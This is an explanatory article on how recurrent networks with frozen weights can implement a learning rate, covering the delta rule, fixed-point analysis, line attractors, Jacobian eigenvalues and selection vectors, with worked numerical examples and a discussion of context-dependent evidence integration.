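# How recurrent networks update values: fixed points, line attractors and the effective learning rate

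## Learning from reward with fixed weights: the background

In a two-armed bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which pays a reward with a probability that the agent does not know. In many experiments the better option switches without warning, so the agent has to keep track of which option is currently better. Animals and people can do this, and so can recurrent neural networks, artificial networks whose units feed their activity back into one another. With suitable training, such a network can keep adapting to rewards even after its designers freeze all its connection weights. To explain how, researchers treat the network as a dynamical system, meaning one whose present state and input determine its next state, and study where that state moves and where it comes to rest.

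Psychologists call the switching version of the task reversal learning. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* compares monkeys with trained networks on a schedule in which one option is rewarded on 70% of the trials on which the subject picks it and the other on 30%. The two probabilities swap once, at a random trial near the middle of a block. A single failure is weak evidence of a swap, since the better option also fails three times in ten. Three failures in a row are stronger evidence, because they occur about 3% of the time on the better option and 34% of the time on the worse one. Other tasks put a chance step between the choice and the reward. In the two-stage task, which *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* analyses alongside reversal learning, an action leads to one state with probability 0.8 and to another with probability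 0.2, and the probability of reward depends on the state reached.

### The delta rule and the effective learning rate

A very simple agent can follow a switching arm with the delta rule. It keeps a value estimate Q for each arm and, when the chosen arm returns an outcome r (1 for a reward, 0 for nothing), applies

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the outcome minus the expected value, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. With α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0.5, a reward gives an error of 0.5 and moves Q to 0.6. A second reward gives an error of 0.4 and raises Q to 0.68. If the arm then gives no reward, the error is −0.68 and Q drops to 0.544.

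The value 0.544 is the sum of 0.2 times the last outcome, 0.16 times the one before it, 0.128 times the first, and 0.512 times the starting estimate. Each outcome enters with weight α and loses a fraction α of its remaining weight at every later update. A constant learning rate therefore makes the current belief a weighted average of past outcomes with exponentially decaying weights, as *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* explains. Psychologists apply the rule well beyond bandit tasks. For example, *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* uses it to model people's estimates of how often an automated adviser is right.

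A larger α makes the agent's estimate adapt faster to changes in payoff but also makes it noisier. Suppose an agent's estimate has settled near 0.7 for an arm whose payoff probability abruptly falls to 0.3, and the agent keeps choosing that arm. On average, the estimate closes half of the gap in about three trials with α = 0.2, and in between thirteen and fourteen with α = 0.05. If the payoff probability instead stays at 0.7, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.15 with α = 0.2, compared with 0.07 with α = 0.05.

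In the delta rule, α is a number that somebody wrote into the formula. One can measure an equivalent for learners that work quite differently. Foucault and colleagues (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, define the effective learning rate at each step as

(new estimate − old estimate) / (outcome − old estimate),

that is, the change in the estimate divided by the prediction error. For a delta-rule agent the ratio gives back α. For any other agent it still exists whenever the error is not zero, because the calculation needs only the estimates and the outcomes.

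An agent can estimate the value of each arm with a running average by storing two counts, rewards and tries, and dividing the first by the second. After three rewards in four tries, its estimate is 0.75. If the fifth try fails, the estimate falls to 0.6. This is a change of −0.15 for an error of −0.75, so the effective learning rate is 0.2. On the sixth try it will be one sixth, whatever the outcome. The agent behaves exactly like a delta rule with a shrinking learning rate, although it stores only the two counts for each arm and no learning rate.

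Some models compute a changing learning rate explicitly. The model in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* sets the learning rate α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ on each trial, where Ω is the probability that the environment has just changed and τ is the model's relative uncertainty about its current belief. If a change is certain, α equals 1 and the latest outcome replaces the old belief entirely.

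In choice tasks, the agent only picks left or right, so researchers have to infer its value estimate from an internal readout or from its choice probabilities. These probabilities are often expressed as a logit, the log odds of choosing one arm over the other. A logit is not on the scale of reward, so a learning rate computed from it depends partly on how researchers convert preference into value.

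### A network whose weights no longer change

A recurrent network replaces the single number Q with a hidden state h, the list of activity values of all its units at one moment. On every step the network computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),

where u(t) is the input and F is a function whose shape depends on the connection weights. In a plain recurrent network, F multiplies the old state and the input by weight matrices, adds the results, and passes each unit's total through a squashing function such as tanh. For a bandit, the input carries the last action and the last reward. The network needs both, since a reward with no record of the arm that paid it could not favour either arm. A further set of weights reads the next choice out of h.

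During training, an algorithm changes F by adjusting the weights a little at a time over many problems. After training, F is fixed and only h changes. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a network on a series of two-armed bandits with new reward probabilities in each episode, then fixed its weights and gave it further problems. The network still tried both arms and gradually settled on the one that was rewarded more often. Since the weights could not change, this learning must have come from changes in the network's activity. It was also much faster than the weight training. The training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005, while the learning rates that described the trained network's behaviour, in a bandit task with stable and volatile periods, were orders of magnitude larger.

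This division matters to neuroscientists because they do not know whether synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward, change fast enough to support learning from one trial to the next. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* therefore offers a model in which slow reinforcement learning first sets the weights. During the task, the weights stay fixed, and the reward prediction error enters as an input that changes only the network's activity.

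### Fixed points and line attractors

With F frozen, the network can learn about the two arms only through changes in its hidden state. This state is a point in a state space with one axis per unit, and F moves the point at every step. A fixed point is a hidden state that F leaves unchanged under a given input. It is stable, and counts as an attractor, if nearby states move towards it; it is unstable if some of them move away. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) highlight saddles, which attract along most directions and repel along one or a few. A saddle can gather states from a large region and send them on to one of two attractors.

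A line attractor is a line of fixed or nearly fixed points to which nearby states return. It resembles a level gutter lined with felt, where a marble pushed up the side rolls back to the bottom, but one pushed along the gutter stays where the push left it. A two-unit network can behave in the same way if the first unit keeps its value from step to step and the second unit's value halves. From (0.3, 0.8), the state goes to (0.3, 0.4), then to (0.3, 0.2), and approaches (0.3, 0). Every state whose second value is zero is a fixed point, and together these states form the line attractor. Position along the line can store a graded quantity, such as how strongly the network prefers the left arm.

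The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each unit now changes every unit at the next step. In a large network, changing one unit usually changes many others. But along certain directions a small displacement changes only in size, and the eigenvalue of such a direction is the factor by which the displacement shrinks or grows at each step. (If the eigenvalue is complex, the displacement also rotates.) The two-unit network has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and 0.5 across it. If the eigenvalue along the line were 0.98, the stored value would decay by half in about 34 steps, which might be good enough for a short task. If an eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, displacements grow and the fixed point is unstable.

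Different tasks call for different arrangements of such points. According to Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, two points are enough to hold a yes-or-no memory, a line can integrate one graded variable, and a plane can integrate two. A bandit network could in principle use either two points or a line, storing "left is better" as a separate state or as a position on a scale.

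Line attractors also appear in networks that weren't designed to have them. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained networks to judge whether written reviews were favourable. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state one way along a line of approximate fixed points, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction retained information for around 1,000 words, while the average review had about 175. Wins and losses might move the hidden state of a reward-learning network in the same way.

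### Finding the slow points

In a two-unit example one can solve for the fixed points by hand. A trained network with hundreds of units calls for a numerical search, and the standard one comes from Sussillo and Barak. Under a held input u, the speed of the hidden state is the length of the step it is about to take, F(h, u) − h. The search looks for states that make the squared speed

q(h) = |F(h, u) − h|²

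as small as possible. The researcher first runs the trained network on its task and records the hidden states that it visits. Starting from many of these, an optimisation routine adjusts h, leaving the weights and u alone, until q stops falling or drops below a chosen threshold. The researcher keeps the fixed points, where q is practically zero, and also the slow points, where q is small but not zero. The last step is linearisation: at each point one computes the Jacobian, uses it as a linear approximation to F nearby, and inspects its eigenvalues. Sussillo and Barak wrote their equations in continuous time, where a slow direction has an eigenvalue near 0. In a network that updates in discrete steps the corresponding value is 1.

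Simply running the network until it stops moving finds only the stable points and misses the saddles. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory, and most of the others were saddles between them. As the researchers gradually strengthened an input pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory. A bandit network that stored its preference as one of two attractors would have to cross in this way at every reversal.

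The argument for keeping slow points comes from another of their networks, which reported the average of the last two pulses it had received. It stored this memory on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet, but slowly: the researchers simulated 1,000 seconds to trace the drift, while an ordinary run lasted about 30 seconds. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would have missed nearly all of this sheet.

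How slow a point must be is a matter of judgement. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) gives a sensible criterion: the leftover movement at the point should be much smaller than the movement the Jacobian predicts for nearby states. Researchers mostly set a cut-off. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸, after dividing by the number of units. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) requires q below 10⁻¹⁰ without that division, so the two cut-offs are not directly comparable. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead ranks about 1,000 slow points by speed and takes the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each of the slowest 100.

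The linear approximation is accurate only locally. For the review-reading network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured an error of around 10% in a single step, and over many steps the errors accumulated until the linear path diverged from the true one. The approximation also has a theoretical limitation. Where an eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, the linear approximation alone cannot determine whether nearby states move toward the fixed point or away from it, and every point on a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) mentions this problem but adds that it has caused little trouble in practice.

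The fixed points depend on which input u is held constant, because each value of u gives a different rule for updating the state. Sussillo and Barak left the input out for the two memory tasks, whose inputs were brief pulses. They kept it in for a network that produced sine waves, because a constant input specified the frequency and the fixed points did not exist without it. The choice is harder for a bandit network that takes one step per trial, because every input encodes an action and an outcome, and the network may never receive an input of all zeros.

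The fixed points of the delta rule depend on the input. If the input stays at "no new outcome", every value of Q is a fixed point, so the rule looks like a line attractor. If it stays at "reward", only Q = 1 is fixed, and the distance to it is multiplied by 0.8 on each trial when α = 0.2. The learning rate α appears explicitly in the delta rule, but a trained network may have thousands of weights, none of which its designers set to be a learning rate. If such a network behaves as if it had one, we have to work out where that number comes from.

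## How linearised dynamics produce a learning rate

Close to a fixed point, a recurrent network's update along its slowest direction has the same form as the delta rule, with a learning rate equal to one minus that direction's eigenvalue. The algebra also shows when this match fails and why a researcher may find no unit that encodes the learning rate.

### From the Jacobian to the delta rule

Let h* be a fixed point under some constant input, and let δh be the displacement of the hidden state from h*. For small displacements the update F is approximately linear:

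δh(t+1) = J δh(t) + B u(t).

Here u(t) is the input's deviation from its constant value, and J is the Jacobian. B is a second matrix of derivatives, describing how a small change in each input changes each unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this equation to analyse their review-reading networks. In the linear approximation, inputs do not interact, so the state after many words is the sum of the words' individual effects. An input first adds Bu to the state, and after k more steps its contribution is JᵏBu.

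To get from hundreds of units to one variable, take the slowest direction and its left eigenvector l, the row vector for which lJ = λl. Multiplying the whole equation by l, and writing z for l·δh, gives

z(t+1) = λz(t) + (l·B)u(t).

The variable z is a weighted sum of the units' activities, and it evolves independently of the other directions. At each step, the eigenvalue λ sets how much of the old z remains, and l·B sets how much a new input changes it. The vector l is also called the selection vector because it determines how much of an input ends up in the slow direction.

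The selection vector can differ in direction from the slow direction. Suppose unit 1 keeps 0.8 of its own activity and receives 0.5 of unit 2's, while unit 2 keeps only 0.2 of its own. The slow direction, with eigenvalue 0.8, runs along unit 1. A pulse into unit 2 also has a lasting effect, because unit 2 passes activity to unit 1 before its own activity fades. The selection vector is (1, 0.83), so the lasting effect of a pulse into unit 2 is 0.83 times that of an equal pulse into unit 1.

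The delta rule, rearranged, is

Q(t+1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + αr(t).

Matching the coefficients on the old value gives α = 1 − λ. An eigenvalue of 0.8 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.2, and an eigenvalue of 0.98 to a learning rate of 0.02. If the network takes n steps per trial, the learning rate per trial is 1 − λⁿ. With λ = 0.98 and ten steps per trial, about 82% of the old value remains at the next trial, so the learning rate per trial is about 0.18.

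The match holds only if the eigenvalue is a real number between 0 and 1 and the hidden state stays where the linear approximation is good. The other directions must also fade quickly or have little effect on the readout, since otherwise the influence of old outcomes decays as a mixture of several exponentials. In the Yelp network, the two directions after the slowest one kept information for about 100 words, which is long enough to contribute over an average review.

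### A learning rate in two units

A network with two units is enough to show how a learning rate can be present without appearing anywhere in the network. Let the two units have activities h₁ and h₂, and let

J = [[0.45, 0.35], [0.35, 0.45]].

Each unit receives the outcome r through an input weight of 0.1, and the value estimate is Q = h₁ + h₂. Adding the two units' updates together gives

Q(t+1) = 0.8Q(t) + 0.2r(t),

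which is the delta rule with α = 0.2. The sum of the two activities has eigenvalue 0.8 and their difference has eigenvalue 0.1.

If the units start at 0.4 and 0.1, then Q is 0.5. A reward moves them to 0.315 and 0.285, which raises Q to 0.6. A second reward raises Q to 0.68, and a failure then lowers it to 0.544, as in the delta-rule example with the same outcomes. Both units are then at 0.272. The initial difference between them has almost vanished, and it never affected Q.

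The learning rate of 0.2 depends on all four recurrent weights together. No single weight equals it, and neither unit's activity represents it. If the first unit's weight onto itself rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the larger eigenvalue becomes 0.854, and activity along the slow direction decays by a fraction of 0.146 per step. With the original weights, removing the second unit leaves a network that keeps 0.45 of its value per step and loses 0.55. An experimenter who silenced one unit would therefore see a large change in the learning rate, and could wrongly infer that the unit had encoded it.

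### Retention and gain are separate

The delta rule weights the new outcome by α and the old estimate by 1 − α, so the two weights always sum to 1. The corresponding weights in a network don't have to. Doubling both input weights in the two-unit example gives Q(t+1) = 0.8Q(t) + 0.4r(t). Old outcomes fade at the same rate as before, but under a constant reward of 1, Q now settles at 2 instead of 1.

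The readout's scale affects the measured learning rate. Starting from Q = 0.5, a reward moves the altered network's readout to 0.8, and the formula for the effective learning rate gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A failure moves the readout to 0.4, and the formula gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This difference is an artefact of the scale. Halving the readout first, so that it runs from 0 to 1, gives an effective learning rate of 0.2 for both outcomes.

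The linear networks in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson, 2026) show the same separation. Along one direction of the task, an input from k steps ago reaches the output multiplied by c·bᵏ·a, where a, b and c are the scales of the input, recurrent and output weights. Only b affects how quickly the memory fades. The product ca sets the gain, and training can adjust b and ca independently.

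When the data consist of choices, gain is also confounded with randomness. Models of choice commonly use the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the option's value and β, the inverse temperature, sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, put a weight γ on the reward:

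V ← (1 − α)V + αγr.

If values start at zero, doubling γ doubles every value, and halving β then restores every choice probability. Choices therefore look the same whether a strong response to reward is combined with noisy choice or a weak response with consistent choice. The paper says the data determine the ratio β/γ, but substituting the learning rule into the choice rule gives the product βγ. The learning rate α does not have this problem, because rescaling the values does not change how quickly old rewards lose their influence.

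In practice, the learning rate α can still be hard to estimate. In the deterministic task in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, α and the softmax temperature were so strongly negatively correlated that the researchers could not estimate them independently. They fixed α at 0.06 and repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20.

Some behavioural models already let retention and gain vary more independently. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* fits rats' choices with four free parameters: a learning rate for the chosen option, a forgetting rate for the unchosen one, and separate strengths for reward and non-reward. Such a model is closer than the textbook delta rule to what a linearised network can do.

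### Holding a value and updating it

This derivation seems to conflict with the idea of a line attractor. Holding a value indefinitely requires λ = 1, but α = 1 − λ then gives a learning rate of zero. A network with λ = 1 and additive input would keep a running total of its outcomes without discounting older ones.

The conflict disappears once the input is taken into account. Suppose outcomes arrive only on some steps, and let m be 1 on those steps and 0 on the others. The delta rule becomes

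Q(t+1) = Q(t) + αm(t)(r(t) − Q(t)),

and the derivative of the new value with respect to the old one is 1 − αm. With α = 0.2, the eigenvalue is therefore 1 between outcomes and 0.8 on an outcome step.

The two-unit network cannot do this because its Jacobian is the same for every input. Its value also decays on steps without outcomes, and after five of them only 33% is left. A nonlinear network can do better because its Jacobian depends on the input. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) defines both matrices of derivatives as functions of state and input, although its analysis uses fixed points under zero input. In a tanh network, this dependence comes from the slope of the tanh function. A unit that feeds back onto itself with weight 1 has a slope of 1 when its total input is 0, and 0.8 when its total input is 0.48. An outcome that changes a unit's total input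 can therefore change how much of the old state is kept. Gated units can do this more directly.

In a two-armed bandit, the Jacobian must depend on the action even if every step brings an outcome. The standard delta rule multiplies the chosen arm's old value by 0.8 and leaves the other arm's value unchanged, so no single Jacobian can describe both choices. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) similarly find that their linear filters need dynamics that vary with the action in hidden-state problems where actions affect the transitions.

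A linear network with fixed dynamics can instead let both values decay at the same rate and add an input to the chosen arm's value, provided that each combination of action and outcome has its own input line. This gives the "forgetting" variant of the rat model, in which the learning and forgetting rates are equal. A linear mechanism could therefore explain an animal's choices if its unchosen values decay as fast as its chosen ones, but not if the unchosen values stay constant.

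The eigenvalues at a zero-input fixed point are therefore not enough to tell how fast a network learns from outcomes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised around the average word as well as around zero input and found the same results, because the average word was almost exactly zero in their encoding. The same agreement cannot be assumed for a bandit network that receives an outcome on every step, so one has to compute a Jacobian for each type of outcome. The eigenvalues of these Jacobians multiply along a sequence of trials only if the Jacobians share their slow direction. If that direction changes from one outcome to the next, the memory of an old reward depends on the product of the whole matrices.

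### Two kinds of line

The term "line attractor" can be confusing here because fixed points can form a line in two ways. In the usual sense, all the points are fixed under the same input, normally zero. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats fixed points found without input as the states of accumulated evidence that a network can store as short-term memory.

A line of fixed points can also appear when a researcher varies the input. If the reward stays constant at r, the two-unit network has one fixed point, with both units at r/2. Repeating the analysis for every r between 0 and 1 produces a line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Each point exists only under its own reward size, so the line is not a line attractor, although it looks like one on a plot. Once the input stops, the state moves towards (0, 0), shrinking by a fifth on every step. Each fixed point of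 Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network also existed only under its own input.

The simplest way to distinguish a line of stored values from the line of fixed points traced out by reward size is to switch off the input and see whether the state stays where it is. The eigenvalue also distinguishes them, since it is 1 along the first line and 1 − α at each point of the second. A network that holds its value between outcomes and updates it on outcome steps can have both lines, and they may coincide. They do in the delta rule with m, because every value the rule can store is also the fixed point for a constant reward of that size.

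### When the network has to store something about the rate

A constant learning rate is a property of the map from one state to the next, so the network does not need to store it in its activity. Two networks with different constant rates differ in their weights. Within a single network with frozen weights and a constant rate, no unit's activity can correlate with the rate, because the rate does not vary.

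A learning rate that differs only between types of outcome requires no additional mechanism. If rewards move the estimate by 0.3 of the error and failures by 0.1, the Jacobian takes one value for a reward and another for a failure. The outcome is already part of the input, so it determines which value applies.

If the learning rate depends on the past, the hidden state may need to carry more than the value estimate. Of two agents that count rewards and tries, one might have had three rewards in four tries and the other thirty in forty. Both estimate the value at 0.75, but after one more failure the first agent's estimate falls to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.732. Since they started with the same estimate and received the same input, their hidden states must have differed in something else, which here is the number of tries. This count needs its own dimension in state space, but the network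 doesn't need a separate unit for it, because any number of units could carry a mixture of the estimate and the count.

Sometimes a varying rate does not need an extra dimension either. The optimal update for a source that switches between two alternatives, which Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, wrote in terms of log odds, is a good example. Let L be the log odds that the first alternative is the current source, H the probability of a switch at each step, and e(t) the log likelihood ratio of the new observation, which measures how strongly it favours the first alternative. Then

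L(t) = ψ(L(t−1)) + e(t),

ψ(L) = L + log[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + exp(L)].

The function ψ discounts the old belief to allow for a possible switch. If H = 0, then ψ(L) = L and evidence accumulates perfectly. If H = 0.5, then ψ(L) = 0 and the past is irrelevant. For H between these values, the slope of ψ plays the role of the eigenvalue, but it depends on L. At L = 0 the slope is 1 − 2H, so the local leak (one minus the slope) is 2H. As the belief grows stronger in either direction, ψ levels off at ±log[(1 − H)/H] and the leak approaches 1. With H = 0.1, the leak is 0.2 at L = 0, 0.47 at L = 2 and 0.86 at L = 4.

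The state is a single number, L, which determines both the belief and the leak. A researcher recording from a network that implemented this rule could decode the leak perfectly from the absolute value of L, but this would not show that the network represented the leak separately.

The update also applies to a bandit in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. A reward on the left arm adds log(7/3), or 0.85, to L, the log odds that left is better, and a failure subtracts the same amount. With H = 0.1, repeated rewards on the left arm, without a failure, bring L to a fixed point at about 2.5, where the leak is 0.58.

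In this example, the effective learning rate on the reward scale falls as the leak on the logit scale rises. The agent expects a reward from the left arm with probability 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is its probability that left is the better arm. At p = 0.5, an outcome moves this expectation by 0.16 of the prediction error. After the long run of rewards, p is 0.84 before the next outcome, and the fraction is 0.09. Both figures leave out the discount for a possible switch on the following trial. The fraction falls because a step of 0.85 in log odds moves a probability much less when the probability is already close to 1.

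People's choices resemble this update. In one experiment by Glaze and colleagues, participants judged which of two triangles on a screen had produced each new star. The source switched with a probability that varied between blocks from 0.05 to 0.95, and nobody told the participants these probabilities. The switch probabilities that best explained their choices correlated with the true ones at 0.72. The full model also fitted their choices better than accumulators with only a leak or only a ceiling. These behavioural results don't show how many neurons, or which ones, carry L.

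A linear network can reproduce the update exactly only when H is 0, 0.5 or 1. At H = 1, the source switches at every step and ψ(L) = −L. The source behaves deterministically at H = 0 and H = 1, and Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a linear filter reproduces the log-scale beliefs exactly when transitions between hidden states are deterministic. When transitions are nearly deterministic, a second linear filter can identify the hidden state with an error close to zero. So a linear network may do nearly as well as the Bayesian rule where switches are rare, although its leak cannot change with belief.

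### Why the argument does not settle what units do

We can rewrite the two-unit network so that one unit carries the whole value. The first new unit is h₁ + h₂ and the second is h₁ − h₂. The first unit's recurrent weight to itself is 0.8, the second's is 0.1, and the weights between them are zero. The input weights are 0.2 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and the readout uses only the first unit. The network behaves identically, but 0.2 now appears as a weight.

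Vastola and Rajan (2026) state in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* that any invertible change of basis leaves a noiseless linear network's response unchanged, provided it is applied consistently to the input, recurrent and output weights. The network's behaviour therefore cannot show whether it stores its value in one unit or across many.

This freedom depends on linearity. A tanh network applies tanh to each unit separately, and tanh(h₁ + h₂) is not tanh(h₁) + tanh(h₂). In *Identifiability of discrete-time neural networks*, Albertini and Sontag proved that for tanh and similar functions, and for all but exceptional choices of weights, a network's responses to every possible input sequence determine its weights, except that one can reorder the units or flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit. For two units that leaves 8 equivalent networks,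 whereas the linear network has infinitely many. Near a fixed point the linear argument still holds approximately, because tanh is nearly linear over small changes in its input. Over the full range of activity, however, the individual units are a privileged set of axes.

Noise also restricts the choice, because two linear networks with the same average response can differ in how reliable their output is if some directions of activity are noisier than others. Vastola and Rajan found that training from small initial weights favours the less noisy directions, and that with enough noise the best solution may be to ignore the input. Penalties on activity matter too. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives conditions under which networks with biological constraints, even linear ones, give each variable its own units. These conditions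 concern which combinations of values the variables can take.

Experiments with trained networks suggest that the answer depends on the type of unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares networks that perform two tasks, responding away from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with softplus units, whose output is never negative, 74% of the units specialised in one task. In networks with tanh units only 30% did, and removing them also damaged the other task. The tanh networks still separated the tasks, but by using different directions in state space rather than different units. Neither task involved reward learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning rates, but they show that examining only single units can miss a separation across the population.

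The argument about units therefore shows only that a network can have a learning rate that no unit encodes. A particular trained network may still have a unit that closely tracks its learning rate, and only an analysis of that network can determine whether it does.

### How training sets the eigenvalue

For linear networks, theorists can derive how training reaches the required eigenvalue. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that receives random noise and is trained to output a leaky sum of it, in which an input from time t ago has weight exp(−c* t). The constant c* is the required rate of forgetting. In the paper's continuous-time equations, activity decays at a rate of 1 on its own and the recurrent connections counteract the decay, so the recurrent weights need an eigenvalue of 1 − c*.

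If the initial weights are small, training has two phases. First the input and output weights turn towards a common direction, and the recurrent weights grow along it. A single eigenvalue leaves the cluster formed by the others. In the second phase this outlier moves until it reaches 1 − c*, while the rest of the cluster barely changes. In one run with 250 units and c* = 0.2, the outlier settled near 0.8. Over one unit of time such a network keeps exp(−0.2), or 82%, of its value, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0.18. Bordelon and colleagues call the result a "detuned line attractor", meaning a line along which the stored value slowly leaks away. After the first phase, two numbers describe the whole process: the rate of forgetting c and the scale u of the input and output weights. The error is

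u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*),

which is zero when c = c* and u = 1. Training thus has to find the retention and the gain separately, as the derivation implies.

With large initial weights, the cluster of eigenvalues is instead wide enough to include 1 − c*, so the network can produce the required decay by mixing timescales it already has. In an example with a target eigenvalue of 0.7, Bordelon and colleagues saw no eigenvalue move visibly during training. The network still forgot at the right rate, but no single direction accounted for this decay.

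A more extreme counterexample is a chain of units that passes each input along without feedback. Bordelon and colleagues show that such a chain can approximate the leaky sum. In discrete time, a chain of twenty units can hold the last twenty outcomes. With readout weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, its output matches a delta rule with α = 0.2, except that it omits older outcomes, which have a combined weight of about 1% in the delta rule. Every eigenvalue of the chain is zero, so the formula α = 1 − λ would give a learning rate of 1. An effective learning rate measured from behaviour therefore does not guarantee that the network has a matching eigenvalue.

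The eigenvalue a network learns also depends on the statistics of its input. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, developed an analytical theory of how such networks learn, and Fokam and colleagues extended it to inputs that are correlated over time. In one of their tasks, the target's correlation with past inputs fell by a factor of 0.6 for each step back. With uncorrelated inputs, the recurrent weight settled at 0.6. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3, it settled at 0.41, and when they had a correlation of 0.6, it returned to zero, because the latest input already contained all the useful information about the earlier ones. The match with the delta rule still holds if the target is itself a delta-rule average of the inputs, because an eigenvalue of 1 − α then gives zero error whatever the correlations. But a network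 trained on some other target may settle on a different rate from the one suggested by the target's correlations with past inputs.

All these calculations concern linear networks whose training target specified how quickly to forget. A network trained on choices and rewards has to learn a useful rate from its successes and failures, and its Jacobian can change with every input. Bordelon and colleagues leave it to future experiments to establish how far their results apply to nonlinear networks.

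## Networks that accumulate evidence: moving dots and a mouse decision task

Slow directions and selection vectors also appear in nonlinear networks that were not trained to forget at a given rate. Researchers have analysed them closely in perceptual decision tasks, where a network receives noisy observations and then picks one of two answers. These tasks involve little or no learning from reward, so the observations replace the outcomes in the delta rule. The quantities of interest are still how long an observation's effect lasts and how large it is.

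### Motion and colour in one network

For *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to watch a patch of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could require opposite answers under the two cues. The monkeys learned to rely on the relevant feature and largely ignored the other.

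Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit responses in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. Strong motion that the monkey should ignore moved the population's activity further along its motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. These responses did not fit the idea that a gate filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the evidence adds up to a choice.

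To find out how a circuit could ignore an input received at nearly full strength, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. At every step, the network received noisy motion and colour signals and an input indicating the context. At the end of the stimulus, it had to output +1 or −1, depending on the relevant signal. The context input did not change the strength of the sensory inputs, and the training did not specify how the network should choose between them.

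The researchers then searched for fixed points with the sensory inputs off and the context input on. In each context, the fixed points formed an approximate line attractor with a stable attractor at each end, one for each choice. The two lines lay in different parts of state space, and each existed only with its own context input. As relevant evidence came in, the state moved gradually along the line for the current context.

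The irrelevant input also moved the state along the line, but only briefly. Mante and colleagues started the network at a fixed point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse. A motion pulse at first moved the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. The recurrent dynamics then carried the state further in the same direction in the motion context, but back to roughly its starting point in the colour context. Colour pulses showed the opposite pattern.

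As a two-variable example, let x be the position along the line attractor and y the activity off the line, both starting at 0. At every step, x becomes x + ky and y halves. A motion pulse adds 0.3 to x and 0.6 to y, while a colour pulse adds 0.3 to x and −0.6 to y. Suppose the motion cue sets k to 0.25. After a motion pulse, ky adds 0.15 to x on the next step, then 0.075, and eventually 0.3 in total, so x ends at 0.6. After a colour pulse, the same contributions are negative, and x returns to 0. If the colour cue sets k to −0.25, a colour pulse moves x to 0.6 and a motion pulse has no lasting effect on x.

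The line attractor points in the same direction under both cues, and both pulses arrive at full strength. The selection vector changes from (1, 0.5) under the motion cue to (1, −0.5) under the colour cue. The selection vector also turned with the context in the trained network. At every fixed point along the line, it projected strongly onto the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one. The context input can turn the selection vector without changing the network's weights because it changes the Jacobian.

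The weight a network gives to a piece of evidence thus depends on the alignment between the selection vector and the push that the evidence gives to the hidden state. If the lengths of both are fixed, the lasting effect is largest when the angle between them is 0°, half as large at 60° and zero at 90°. Beyond 90°, the same evidence counts for the opposite answer. A network that learned from reward could use the same mechanism to give an outcome more weight in one situation than in another, without changing the slow eigenvalue or the strength of the reward signal. An experimenter who measured only the strength of the reward signal would miss this difference.

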